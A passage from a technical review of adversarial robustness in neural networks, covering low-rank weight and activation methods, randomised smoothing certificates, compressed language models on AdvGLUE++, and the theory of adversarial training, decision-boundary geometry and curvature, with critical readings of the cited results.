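With half the parameters removed, the best CondLR network beat the full network by 5.7 points. With 80% removed, it was 4 points behind the full network but 10 points ahead of plain low-rank training. On MNIST, with the small network LeNet5 and a budget of 0.06, CondLR scored 96.7% and 95.1% at these two sizes, against 93.3% for the full network.

The condition number does not explain these results well. Setting τ to 0 gives every layer the lowest possible condition number, 1, but this setting had the lowest robust accuracy of the three at 50% compression and the highest at 80%. Cayley SGD also keeps the condition number at 1, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

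### Penalising the spread of the singular values

Schotthöfer and colleagues replace the hard band with a penalty. For the r by r core S of a layer, the penalty is

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, with α² = ‖S‖_F² / r,

where I is the identity matrix and α² is the average squared singular value. R equals √r times the standard deviation of the squared singular values, so it is zero only when they are all equal. The network then minimises L + βR, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

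Gradient descent on R alone changes each singular value σ at the rate −2σ(σ² − α²)/R, so values above α shrink and values below it grow. If a layer has singular values 2 and 1, then α² is 2.5 and R is 2.12, so the larger value falls at a rate of 2.83 while the smaller one rises at 1.41. The Frobenius norm therefore falls too. Any gain in robustness may come partly from smaller weights, which is also a problem in experiments with the nuclear norm.

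The paper also proves that a layer's condition number is at most exp(R / (√2 σ_r²)), where σ_r is the smallest singular value. For the values 2 and 1 this gives 4.5, compared with a true condition number of 2. The bound becomes useless when σ_r is tiny, but the training method, RobustDLRT, regularly discards tiny singular values. One iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradients of the ordinary loss with respect to U and V.
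2. Add these gradients to U and V as extra columns, and make all the columns perpendicular and of length one. This doubles the rank to 2r.
3. Rewrite S as a 2r by 2r core in terms of the new columns.
4. Take several gradient steps on this core to lower L + βR. The experiments used 10 steps in most networks and 75 on ImageNet.
5. Compute the singular values of the core and drop the smallest ones, as long as their combined size stays below a set fraction of the Frobenius norm. The number left is the new rank.

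The rank of each layer can therefore rise or fall during training, whereas CondLR requires a rank chosen in advance. The penalty pushes small singular values up, which could have stopped the last step from removing them, but the compressed networks were about the same size with and without it. On ImageNet the penalty lengthened each pass through the data from about 26 to 28 minutes.

The factors need perpendicular columns, because otherwise the singular values of S are not those of W. When Schotthöfer and colleagues applied the penalty to factors without them, clean accuracy in one test fell from 94.6% to 88.6%, and robust accuracy fell from 78.7% to 73.8%.

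### Results under one-step attacks

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 classes of land use. The paper calls its main attack l2 FGSM, but the formula divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of its l2 norm. The budget therefore limits how much each input value can change, as in an l-infinity attack, but most values change by less than the limit. An ordinary FGSM step with the same limit would change every value by the full amount and usually do more damage.

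The table gives robust accuracy under this attack with a budget of 0.3. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them together.

| Network and data | Full network (%) | Plain low-rank (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 54.96 | 43.39 | 53.30 |
| VGG11, UCM | 39.45 | 28.92 | 32.85 |
| ViT-B/16, UCM | 89.71 | 62.45 | 69.94 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 34.97 | 28.74 | 32.77 |
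| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 31.76 | 21.59 | 30.77 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 32.09 | 30.32 | 38.05 |

The low-rank VGG networks had about 95% fewer parameters than the full networks, and the transformers had 73% to 88% fewer. The penalty improved on plain low-rank training in all six cases, by 4 to 10 points. On UCM, it recovered 86% of the robustness that VGG16 lost to compression, but only 27% for the transformer. The remaining gap for VGG16 was 1.7 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The penalised network beat the full one only for the transformer on CIFAR-10.

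These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the paper reports results at the best β for each network and attack. For VGG16 on UCM, the best β was 0.075 under FGSM, 0.15 under the Mixup attack and 0.2 under the Jitter attack. Anyone deploying the network would have to choose a single value without knowing the attack.

On ImageNet, the method removed 58% of the parameters of ViT-L/32, a larger transformer. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction was correct.

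| Attack and budget | Full network | Plain low-rank | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.37 | 72.27 | 72.25 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 43.58 | 42.70 | 43.17 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 31.42 | 30.32 | 35.11 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 16.03 | 15.47 | 25.24 |
| Jitter, 0.035 | 43.09 | 43.98 | 48.22 |
| Jitter, 0.045 | 35.57 | 38.44 | 43.51 |

The Jitter attack takes five steps and adds random noise to the network's output probabilities before computing each gradient. The penalty helped at both Jitter budgets. Under FGSM, the penalty made almost no difference at the smallest budget and added nearly 10 points at the largest, where FGSM is least reliable.

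Schotthöfer and colleagues also trained VGG16 on UCM with batches in which half the images were FGSM examples. The table shows accuracy under FGSM.

| Budget | Full network (%) | Plain low-rank (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.61 | 92.55 | 92.49 |
| 0.1 | 91.91 | 91.91 | 92.49 |
| 0.5 | 91.90 | 87.98 | 90.98 |
| 0.75 | 89.61 | 85.37 | 89.56 |
| 1.0 | 89.91 | 82.96 | 89.42 |

The penalised network's accuracy was within a percentage point of the full network's. But the networks were trained and tested on the same one-step attack, so accuracies near 90% at such large budgets are more likely to reflect the overfitting to FGSM that Mądry and colleagues observed than real robustness.

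In another test, the attacker knew the architecture but not the compressed weights, and built the adversarial images on the full network. At a budget of 1.0, the compressed VGG16 on UCM labelled 84.8% of them correctly with the penalty and 76.0% without it. The full network labelled 33.2% correctly, but that comparison is unfair because the attacker used its gradients.

### Results under stronger attacks

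The paper's largest gains are against Mixup, a five-step attack that combines the losses on several dimmed copies of an image. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.75, the penalised VGG16 scored 81.3% and the full network 16.1%. But the same penalised design with the same β scored 32.8% under one-step FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Both attacks cap the change to each pixel value, so any image that FGSM can alter to fool the network within 0.3 is also vulnerable at 0.75. Robust accuracy at 0.75 is therefore at most about 33%, and Mixup missed most of the adversarial examples.

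An appendix gives PGD results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The figures for CondLR and Cayley SGD come from a later version of the paper by Savostianova and colleagues, so the set-ups may differ slightly.

| Method | Parameters removed | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 63.0 | 40.8 | 29.9 |
| Cayley SGD | 0% | 67.7 | 40.9 | 23.6 |
| Plain low-rank | 95% | 59.3 | 31.8 | 15.0 |
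| With penalty | 94% | 62.6 | 34.8 | 16.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 50% | 67.0 | 56.9 | 54.6 |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 61.0 | 33.7 | 24.0 |

Under PGD, the penalty still improved accuracy, but only by 1.6 to 3.3 points. At a budget of 0.3, the penalised network was little more than half as accurate as the full network, whereas under FGSM with a nominal budget of 0.3 it trailed by only 2.2 points. The two budgets may not be comparable, but the FGSM result does not carry over to PGD.

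CondLR at 50% compression looks far better than everything else in the table, but its accuracy levels off as the attack budget grows, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Between budgets of 0.16 and 0.3, its accuracy fell by less than 5 points, while the full network's fell by 18. The CondLR network may be robust on about half the images, or PGD may be getting no useful gradient on them. An attack that needs no gradients could distinguish these two explanations, but the paper tests CondLR only with FGSM and PGD.

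### The same penalty at full rank

Schotthöfer and colleagues also applied their penalty to the full weight matrices of VGG16 on UCM. With β = 0.1, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 rose from 55.0% to 68.0%, compared with 53.3% for the penalised low-rank network. With β = 0.05 it rose to 59.3%. The three weakest penalties lowered it, two of them slightly and the third, β = 0.01, to 48.9%. Clean accuracy was 92.5% at β = 0.1. The paper's tables give two figures for clean accuracy without the penalty, 92.4% and 94.4%.

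This is the most informative comparison in the paper, even though it relies on a one-step attack. The gain in robustness came from making the singular values smaller or more equal, and lowering the rank only reduced robustness. Low rank makes the penalty faster to compute, because the computation grows with the cube of the matrix size and the core matrix is small.

Barsbey and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they changed only the learning rate. A higher initial rate made a network more robust to l-infinity attacks at first, but the benefit quickly disappeared once the weights began to concentrate in a few rows.

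### Low-rank activations

A network can also have low rank in its activations, the numbers that a layer outputs. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, push the activations of all training images towards one small subspace. Computing the singular values of such a large set after every update would take too long, and treating each batch separately could put every batch in a different subspace. They therefore train an auxiliary matrix M of fixed rank, which all batches share, and add two terms to the loss:

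average of ‖Mᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖² + average of |1 − ‖a‖|.

Here, a is the list of activations for one image and b is a learned shift. The first term is small only if M leaves the shifted activations almost unchanged, which requires them to lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The second term prevents the network from making the first term small by shrinking a and b to nearly zero. After each update, the training algorithm reduces M to its fixed rank. Classification doesn't use M, so the trained network keeps its original architecture.

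Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with 20-step PGD under l-infinity budgets. In the transferred attack, they generated the adversarial images using a normally trained network and tested the regularised one on them. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Budget | Normal, direct attack | Regularised, direct attack | Regularised, transferred attack |
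|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 31.0 | 78.5 | 56.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 20/255 | 4.5 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 20/255 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 23.6 |

For ResNet-50, transferred attacks made without access to the network succeeded more often than direct PGD, which had full access. A strong direct attack should do at least as well, because an attacker with full access can always reuse the transferred images. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 56.8% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255. At the larger budget, direct PGD failed on more than half the images even though adversarial examples existed within that budget. The network's gradients most likely did not point towards them. Accuracy under direct PGD also barely fell as the budget grew, which is another sign of gradient masking.

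Sanyal and colleagues ran the transferred attack because they suspected that the low-rank structure might mask gradients, but they still treat the results of the direct attack as evidence of robustness. The low-rank network's 56.8% accuracy on the transferred attack doesn't show an improvement over the normal network's 31.0%, because images built to fool one network usually fool another less often. A fair test would compare the low-rank network with a second, normally trained network on the same images.

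On ResNet-18, this reversal did not appear under PGD, and the gains were much smaller. One regularised layer added 4.6 points at 8/255, and two added 10.9. The reversal did appear under DeepFool, which uses gradients to look for the nearest decision boundary. Fooling the network with one regularised layer on 99% of images took changes averaging 17% of the image's l2 length in a direct attack, but only 4.7% with transferred images.

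The PGD attack was probably weak. It left the normally trained ResNet-18 with 26.7% accuracy at 8/255, whereas Goldblum and colleagues' attack, at the same perturbation size, made normally trained ResNets misclassify almost every image.

Sanyal and colleagues also tried imposing the rank limit with an extra linear layer in the same position. This network was no more robust than a normal one, so the rank limit alone did not produce the gains. They suggest that such a layer blocks useful gradients early in training, while their added loss terms do not.

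Tests with random noise give clearer evidence of a benefit, because they don't use gradients. With Gaussian noise on 40% of the pixels, the regularised ResNet-50 scored 75.1% and the normal one 69.7%. The regularised ResNet-18 also scored 75.1%, and the normal one 57.7%. Low-rank activations therefore seem to reduce the effect of random noise, but random changes are much easier to resist than changes an attacker has chosen.

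### Guarantees from low-rank data

An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a certificate gives a lower bound. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, use low rank to improve certificates from randomised smoothing. This technique adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each direction, and the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂. Then no change with an l2 length below

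(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this radius is 0.64. It holds against every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented. Because the classifier estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

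More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. Low rank eases this trade-off. Noise added to an image with n numbers has a total length of about σ√n. If images lie near a subspace with r dimensions, the classifier can restrict the noise to that subspace, which reduces the total length to about σ√r. It can then use a σ that is √(n/r) times larger for the same total noise. Each channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 numbers, and Awasthi and colleagues kept 200 dimensions per channel, which allows σ to be about 2.3 times larger.

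The method uses principal component analysis to find the subspace in which the training images vary most. It projects inputs onto this subspace before they reach the network and trains the smoothed classifier on PGD examples. The earlier smoothing method it is compared with also trains on PGD examples, so adversarial training does not explain the difference between them.

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within that radius changes the label. On CIFAR-10, both methods could reach a certified accuracy of 35% at an l2 radius of 1.0, but when they did, the low-rank method had a clean accuracy of about 65% and the earlier method about 50%. At very small radii the earlier method did better, because the projection discards some useful detail.

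Guarantees against l-infinity attacks are harder to obtain. An l-infinity change of size ε can have an l2 length of ε√n, so the usual conversion divides the l2 radius by √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. With a projection, the divisor can instead be the greatest l2 length that an l-infinity change of size 1 can have after projection. This number lies between √r and √n. Low rank alone does not make it small, because the subspace must also contain no directions that spread across many coordinates.

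Awasthi and colleagues looked for suitable subspaces using the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. They found one for CIFAR-10 with a divisor of at most 30.2, so an l2 radius of 1.0 gives an l-infinity radius of 0.033 instead of 0.018. Finding the exact divisor is NP-hard, but their algorithm computes an upper bound, which is enough for a valid guarantee. The radius limits changes to the strengths of the wave patterns, not to pixels, so it isn't comparable to a pixel budget of 8/255.

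### Low-rank language models

Engineers also factorise the weights of language models to save memory. *Decomposed Trust* (final version 2026) compressed LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B by keeping the largest singular values of each matrix. It tested them on AdvGLUE++, an existing collection of sentences that attackers had altered with typos and substituted words. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original sentences to the altered ones. The singular values kept in the compressed models make up 50% of the original total.

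| Model | Film review sentiment | Duplicate questions | Logical inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, compressed | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, not compressed | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, compressed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The results for LLaMA-2 were mixed. The paper tested three compression methods, each at three strengths, for a total of nine compressed models. All nine had smaller falls than the original on duplicate questions, and seven did on sentiment, but six had larger falls on inference. For Qwen-2.5, the falls shrank almost to zero.

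The paper does not give the compressed models' accuracy on the original sentences, so the falls may be small only because accuracy was already low. The same compression cut LLaMA-2's accuracy on a two-choice test of moral judgement from 52.9% to 12.8%, which suggests serious damage. Without any factorisation, the smaller LLaMA-2 model also had smaller falls than the 13B model on all three tasks, so small falls are not specific to low rank.

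The attack was also weak, because it used transferred examples, which were not written to fool the compressed models. Compression may simply have changed the models enough for these examples to fail.

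## Why should adversarial training make a classifier less sensitive?

Adversarial training acts directly on a classifier's outputs, whereas low-rank methods change the weight matrices, which may or may not make the outputs less sensitive. The loss on attacked inputs is high wherever a small change to a training input moves the scores a long way, so lowering it should make the scores more stable around the training data. For a linear classifier, adversarial training is exactly ordinary training with a norm of the weights subtracted from each margin. This result has two partial counterparts for deep networks, a penalty on the Jacobian and a penalty on the length of the decision boundary. Both rest on assumptions that real training meets only approximately.

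### The linear case

Take a two-class linear classifier with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1. Its margin on an input is y(w·x), which is positive when the predicted label is correct. An attacker wants to push the margin down as far as the budget allows. The most that a change of size 1 can shift the score is the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖\_\*, and some change always achieves it. The inner maximisation of adversarial training therefore has a closed-form solution:

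smallest margin within the budget = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\_\*.

The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l-infinity norm is the l1 norm. The table shows the calculation for w = (3, 4), a label of +1, a margin of 2 and a budget of 0.3.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Worst change to the input | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 5 | (−0.18, −0.24) | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | 7 | (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.1 |

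Within the budget, no l2 attack can change the label, but an l-infinity attack can. With weights of (5, 0), which have the same l2 length, the l-infinity attack would take away 1.5 instead of 2.1. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore favours weight vectors with a few large entries over those with many small ones.

The penalty sits inside the loss, so unlike weight decay, it can fade once the classifier is confident enough, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. The l-infinity attack in the table raises the logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.74. If the margin were 10 and the weights the same, the attack would raise the loss by only about 0.0003. An ordinary l1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

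The penalty also doesn't stop the weights from growing. Doubling them doubles both the margin and the amount the attacker can remove from it, so once every training example has a positive margin under attack, larger weights only lower the loss. Adversarial training does determine the direction of the weight vector. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that gradient descent with small steps converges to a fixed direction for the logistic and exponential losses. That direction gives the largest worst-case margin for a weight vector of a given l2 length.

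### What linear regression adds

In regression the classifier's label becomes a number to predict, and the attacker adds ε‖w‖\_\* to the size of each error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the resulting loss,

average of (|error| + ε‖w‖\_\*)²,

with two standard penalties. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared l2 norm of the weights to the squared error, and the Lasso adds a multiple of the l1 norm. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, training against l-infinity attacks gave almost the same weights as the Lasso, including the zeros. Training against l2 attacks resembled ridge regression.

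Adversarial training stops resembling ridge regression when the attack budget is small or large. Suppose there is one training example, whose input x has length 1 and whose target is 1, and let the weight vector be αx. Under l2 attacks with budget ε, the worst-case error is |1 − α| + ε|α|. The best α is exactly 1, a perfect fit, for any budget below 1, and 0 for any budget above 1. Ridge regression with penalty strength λ gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows and stays strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive λ.

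Ribeiro and colleagues prove the general version. When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and adversarial training with a budget below a certain threshold finds the one with the smallest dual norm. The benefit depends on matching the norm used in training to the attacker's. If training finds the perfect fit with the smallest l2 norm and the attacker then uses l-infinity changes, the bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of input features.

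The strength of the penalty also changes during training. Expanding the gradient of the squared loss under l2 attacks shows that it pulls the weights towards zero like a ridge penalty of strength

ε² + ε|error| / ‖w‖₂.

With a budget of 0.3 and weights of length 5, the effective ridge penalty is 0.15 when the error is 1 and 0.096 when the error is 0.1. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) shows that, over a whole training run on Gaussian data with many inputs, the risk evolves, up to constants, as it would in ordinary least squares with a changing learning rate and a changing ridge penalty. If training converges, it ends at a ridge solution.

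None of these formulas applies directly to a deep network, where the sensitivity varies from input to input and no single norm of the weights describes it.

### A penalty on the Jacobian

A ReLU network is linear in patches. As long as a change δ doesn't switch any ReLU on or off,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ,

where J is the Jacobian of the network at x. The most that an attack can then change the scores is ε times the operator norm of J, the largest factor by which J stretches any input change. If both changes are measured in the l2 norm, this factor is the largest singular value of J.

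In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann prove that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on this norm at each training input. The proof matches PGD step by step with the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value of a matrix. The power method multiplies a vector by J and then by its transpose, rescales it and repeats. PGD does the same when it runs an input forward through the network, backpropagates the gradient and projects the perturbation back into the budget. If J is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, each round makes the first component four times larger relative to the second, so the perturbation soon points along the direction the network stretches most.

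The equivalence needs several conditions:

- Every input within the budget lies in the same linear patch as the clean one.
- The attacker maximises the distance between the clean and attacked scores, measured in the l1, l2 or l-infinity norm, and ignores the true label.
- PGD takes infinitely large steps before returning to the budget.
- The trainer adds the attacked term to the clean loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues train on attacked inputs alone.

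Even then, the theorem shows that two procedures are equivalent, but it doesn't guarantee that either finds the worst attack. Computing the operator norm is NP-hard when changes to the input are measured in the l-infinity norm and changes to the scores in the l2 norm.

The condition on the attacker's loss matters most. Suppose a network has two inputs and two scores. Raising the first input by 1 raises both scores by 3, and raising the second input by 1 raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The largest singular value, 4.24, corresponds to the first input, but changing that input never changes the label. An attacker who maximises how far the scores move from their original values would change it anyway. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the difference between the two scores, so an attacker who maximises it would change the second input.

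An attack with a small enough budget ε increases the cross-entropy loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖\_\*, the budget times the dual norm of the loss gradient. This expression generalises the linear formula more directly than the operator norm does. It is accurate only while the gradient stays nearly constant within the budget, which depends on the curvature of the loss.

### Penalising the data or the layers

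Roth and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide ResNet. They compared adversarial training with two penalties, one on the largest singular value of the Jacobian at each training image and one on the spectral norm of each weight matrix. They tuned the penalties so that clean accuracy matched that of the adversarially trained network. Under ten-step attacks, the Jacobian penalty gave about the same robust accuracy as adversarial training across a range of perturbation sizes. The weight-matrix penalty improved robust accuracy only slightly over ordinary training.

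A function of one input shows how the two penalties can differ. Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1, and the score is −1 up to −0.1, rises linearly to 1 at 0.1, and stays there. A network with two ReLUs can compute this function. The function's Lipschitz constant is 10, but its slope is zero at both training inputs, so the Jacobian penalty is already zero. The steep part does no harm where it is, because no attack with a budget below 0.9 changes the score at either training input, but a penalty on the layers would still flatten it.

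In the same example, the Jacobian penalty can miss the steep part. If the steep part began 0.01 away from a training input, the slope at that input would still be zero, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could easily cross it. Adversarial training would penalise the steep part as long as PGD found it, since PGD searches throughout the budget. The two methods agree only where the network is close to linear.

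In the experiments, the adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear for perturbations up to about the budget used in training, even along attack directions. Normally trained networks departed from linearity at much smaller perturbations. Adversarial training also enlarged the linear patches around test images, but not around random points far from the data. The theorem's condition therefore seems to hold roughly at the end of training. It holds less well at the start, so the theorem describes the trained network better than the training process.

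The attacks that Roth and colleagues ran also pointed largely along the top singular directions of the Jacobian, measured at the second-to-last layer. This suggests that the mismatch between the two losses mattered little in these networks. The equivalence helps to explain adversarial training but doesn't reduce the computation needed, because the Jacobian penalty takes about as much computation as adversarial training. The layer penalty needs only one round of the power method per update.

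### Adversarial risk as a perimeter

A different account leaves the weights out altogether. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a two-class classifier by the region A of inputs that it labels 1, and count each error as 1 and each correct label as 0. An attacked example then counts as an error in two cases. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or the classifier gets it right but the other region lies within the budget. This gives the identity

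adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · Per(A),

where Per(A) is the probability of the second case divided by ε. Dividing by ε turns the probability of landing in a thin strip along the boundary into something like the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies near it. The authors call it a nonlocal perimeter because it depends on a whole strip and not just on the boundary itself.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of 1, and the left half has label 0 and the right half label 1. A classifier that splits the square down the middle has an ordinary risk of 0. With an l2 budget of 0.05, a tenth of all inputs lie within reach of the boundary, so the adversarial risk is 0.1, which equals the ordinary risk plus the budget times a perimeter of 2. Moving the boundary sideways by 0.05 raises the ordinary risk to 0.05 and halves the perimeter term to 0.05. The adversarial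 risk is still 0.1, so the best robust classifier need not be unique.

Like the linear penalty, the strip's width depends on the attack norm through the dual norm of the weights. For a straight boundary with weights (3, 4), the dual norm is 7 for l-infinity attacks and 5 for l2 attacks, so the strip is 1.4 times as wide under l-infinity attacks as under l2 attacks of the same size.

Unlike the Jacobian result, the identity is exact for every budget and every classifier, including a deep network. But it applies to the error count, which has no useful gradient, so in practice training minimises a smoother loss. Bungert and colleagues also prove that finding the best region is equivalent to solving a convex problem over functions with values between 0 and 1. However, the problem isn't convex in a network's weights.

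### What has been proved about the boundary

Robust decision boundaries can avoid fine detail. If a strip of label 0 runs through the region with label 1 and is narrower than twice the attacker's budget, an attacker can push every input in the strip across its edge. Even examples correctly labelled 0 there can be misclassified under attack, so relabelling the strip as 1 never raises the adversarial risk and may lower it. Bungert and colleagues use similar smoothing steps to prove that at least one optimal classifier has a boundary that is regular in a technical sense, though other optimal classifiers may have rougher boundaries.

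*Nonlocal perimeters and variations* (2025) finds the same length scale for regions with several pieces. If examples with label 0 can occur anywhere, a region's perimeter equals the sum of its pieces' perimeters only when the pieces are at least twice the budget apart, because the strips of closer pieces overlap.

Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that the nonlocal perimeter penalty approaches an ordinary weighted boundary length as the budget goes to zero. If the data densities are continuous, the weight at each point is the total density of the two classes. Under further conditions, the optimal robust classifiers approach a Bayes classifier, one with the lowest possible ordinary risk. If several Bayes classifiers exist, the limit is one with the shortest weighted boundary.

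For example, suppose both labels are equally likely throughout some part of the input space, with a total density of 1. The ordinary risk is the same wherever the boundary runs there, so ordinary training does not favour a straight boundary over a zigzag. At a budget of 0.01, however, a straight boundary of length 1 adds about 0.01 to the adversarial risk, while a 45-degree zigzag between the same endpoints adds about 0.014.

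With a positive budget ε, the robust boundary may have to move away from the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that the distance it moves is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth with bounded curvature, and to √ε if the Bayes boundary has corners. Their proof assumes that the Bayes classifier is unique and that the difference between the class densities grows steadily with distance from its boundary.

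A rough calculation in two dimensions explains the square root. Cutting off a corner at distance h shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces adversarial risk by about εh. It also mislabels an area of about h², where the densities of the two classes differ by about h, and this adds about h³ to the risk. The reduction is larger than the increase until h reaches about √ε.

The proof uses a similar comparison. Morris and colleagues show that if the boundary had moved too far, removing a small ball from the optimal region would lower the adversarial risk. They avoid a more direct argument because it would have to assume that every optimal boundary is smooth, which nobody has shown.

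An earlier bound on the distance was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST, which has 784 inputs, this factor is 0.994 at a budget of ε = 0.01, so the bound was almost useless. The corresponding factors in the new bounds are 0.01 and 0.1. However, the constant multiplying these factors can grow in proportion to d, which could cancel the improvement for images. The version for finite data also requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) training examples. For MNIST at a budget of 0.1, that is 10^1176 examples, whereas the dataset has 60,000.

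*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) concludes that a classifier's excess adversarial risk is comparable to its excess ordinary risk plus a measure of how exposed its boundary is. In the worst case, part of the excess adversarial risk remains even if the trainer knows the data distribution exactly. The paper leaves open whether boundary exposure helps explain the sensitivity of neural networks.

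### From optimal classifiers to trained networks

The boundary results describe the best of all possible classifiers. A trained network may differ from that classifier because it belongs to a limited family, it is trained on finite data with an approximate attack, and gradient descent may not find the best member of the family.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, partly close this gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They let the number of examples and hidden units grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. The best networks then approach a classifier that, among those with the lowest ordinary risk, has the smallest sum of two terms. The first is the average dual norm of the gradient of its score, and the second measures the size of the weights needed to build it. For a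 linear classifier, the first term is ‖w‖\_\*, the norm from the closed-form case.

The theorem does not fully cover ordinary practice. It assumes that training comes very close to the best possible weights and that the attack finds the true maximum. Its objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular losses, which do not include cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues expect the argument to extend to deep ResNets, but they note that other deep feedforward networks lack the mathematical framework it needs.

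Gradient-based training exposes a further gap in the theory, because Danskin's theorem also requires each input to have a single worst perturbation. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) consider this assumption too strong for most real problems and replace the single worst point with probability distributions over the inputs within the perturbation budget. This gives a valid substitute for the gradient of the perimeter penalty even when several points are equally bad. The result is a first step towards a better-founded algorithm, but it doesn't show that existing PGD training finds a good solution.

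Measurements on deep networks fit the theory. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of l-infinity budgets, using five random seeds for each. Adversarial training lowered the average l1 norm of the input gradients and left more of their entries close to zero. A small budget achieved this with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Robust ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Neither l2 adversarial training nor stronger weight decay made the gradients sparser on a measure that doesn't depend on their overall size, as expected from the dual norms.

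But adversarial training can shrink margins as well as gradients. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* found that the test margins of ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 moved closer to zero as the perturbation budget used in training grew. Accuracy under attack still rose, so the drop in sensitivity outweighed the smaller margins. However, more clean images fell just on the wrong side of the boundary.

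## What does curvature have to do with robustness?

Networks that resist attacks tend to have flatter decision boundaries and loss surfaces than ordinary networks. Penalising the curvature of the loss also gives a network much of the robustness that adversarial training does. Curvature matters because an attacker moves an input some distance, and a loss that rises slowly near the original input may rise faster further away. But a classifier with no curvature is still easy to attack if small changes to the input can shift its scores by more than its margins.

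### Boundary curvature and loss curvature

The decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs where their scores are equal, and its curvature measures how sharply it bends. A straight boundary has curvature 0, and a circular one of radius R has curvature 1/R. The curvature of the loss measures how fast the loss gradient changes as the input moves. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, describes this curvature. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

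The curvature of the loss can differ widely from the curvature of the decision boundary. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has a straight boundary, but its logistic loss is curved. On an input with margin 2, the largest eigenvalue of H, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, is 2.6. Multiplying the weights by five leaves the boundary where it was but lowers this eigenvalue to 0.028, because the classifier is now so confident on this input that its loss there is almost flat.

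Boundary curvature doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) derives the curvature from F, the difference between the two scores. The curvature in a given direction is the second derivative of F in that direction divided by the length of F's gradient. Multiplying F by five multiplies both by five, so the curvature stays the same.

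### Flat boundaries and random noise

Boundary curvature helps explain why networks can withstand random noise and still fail against tiny changes chosen by an attacker. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compared the smallest change that alters a label when the attacker may use any direction, only one random direction, or the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions.

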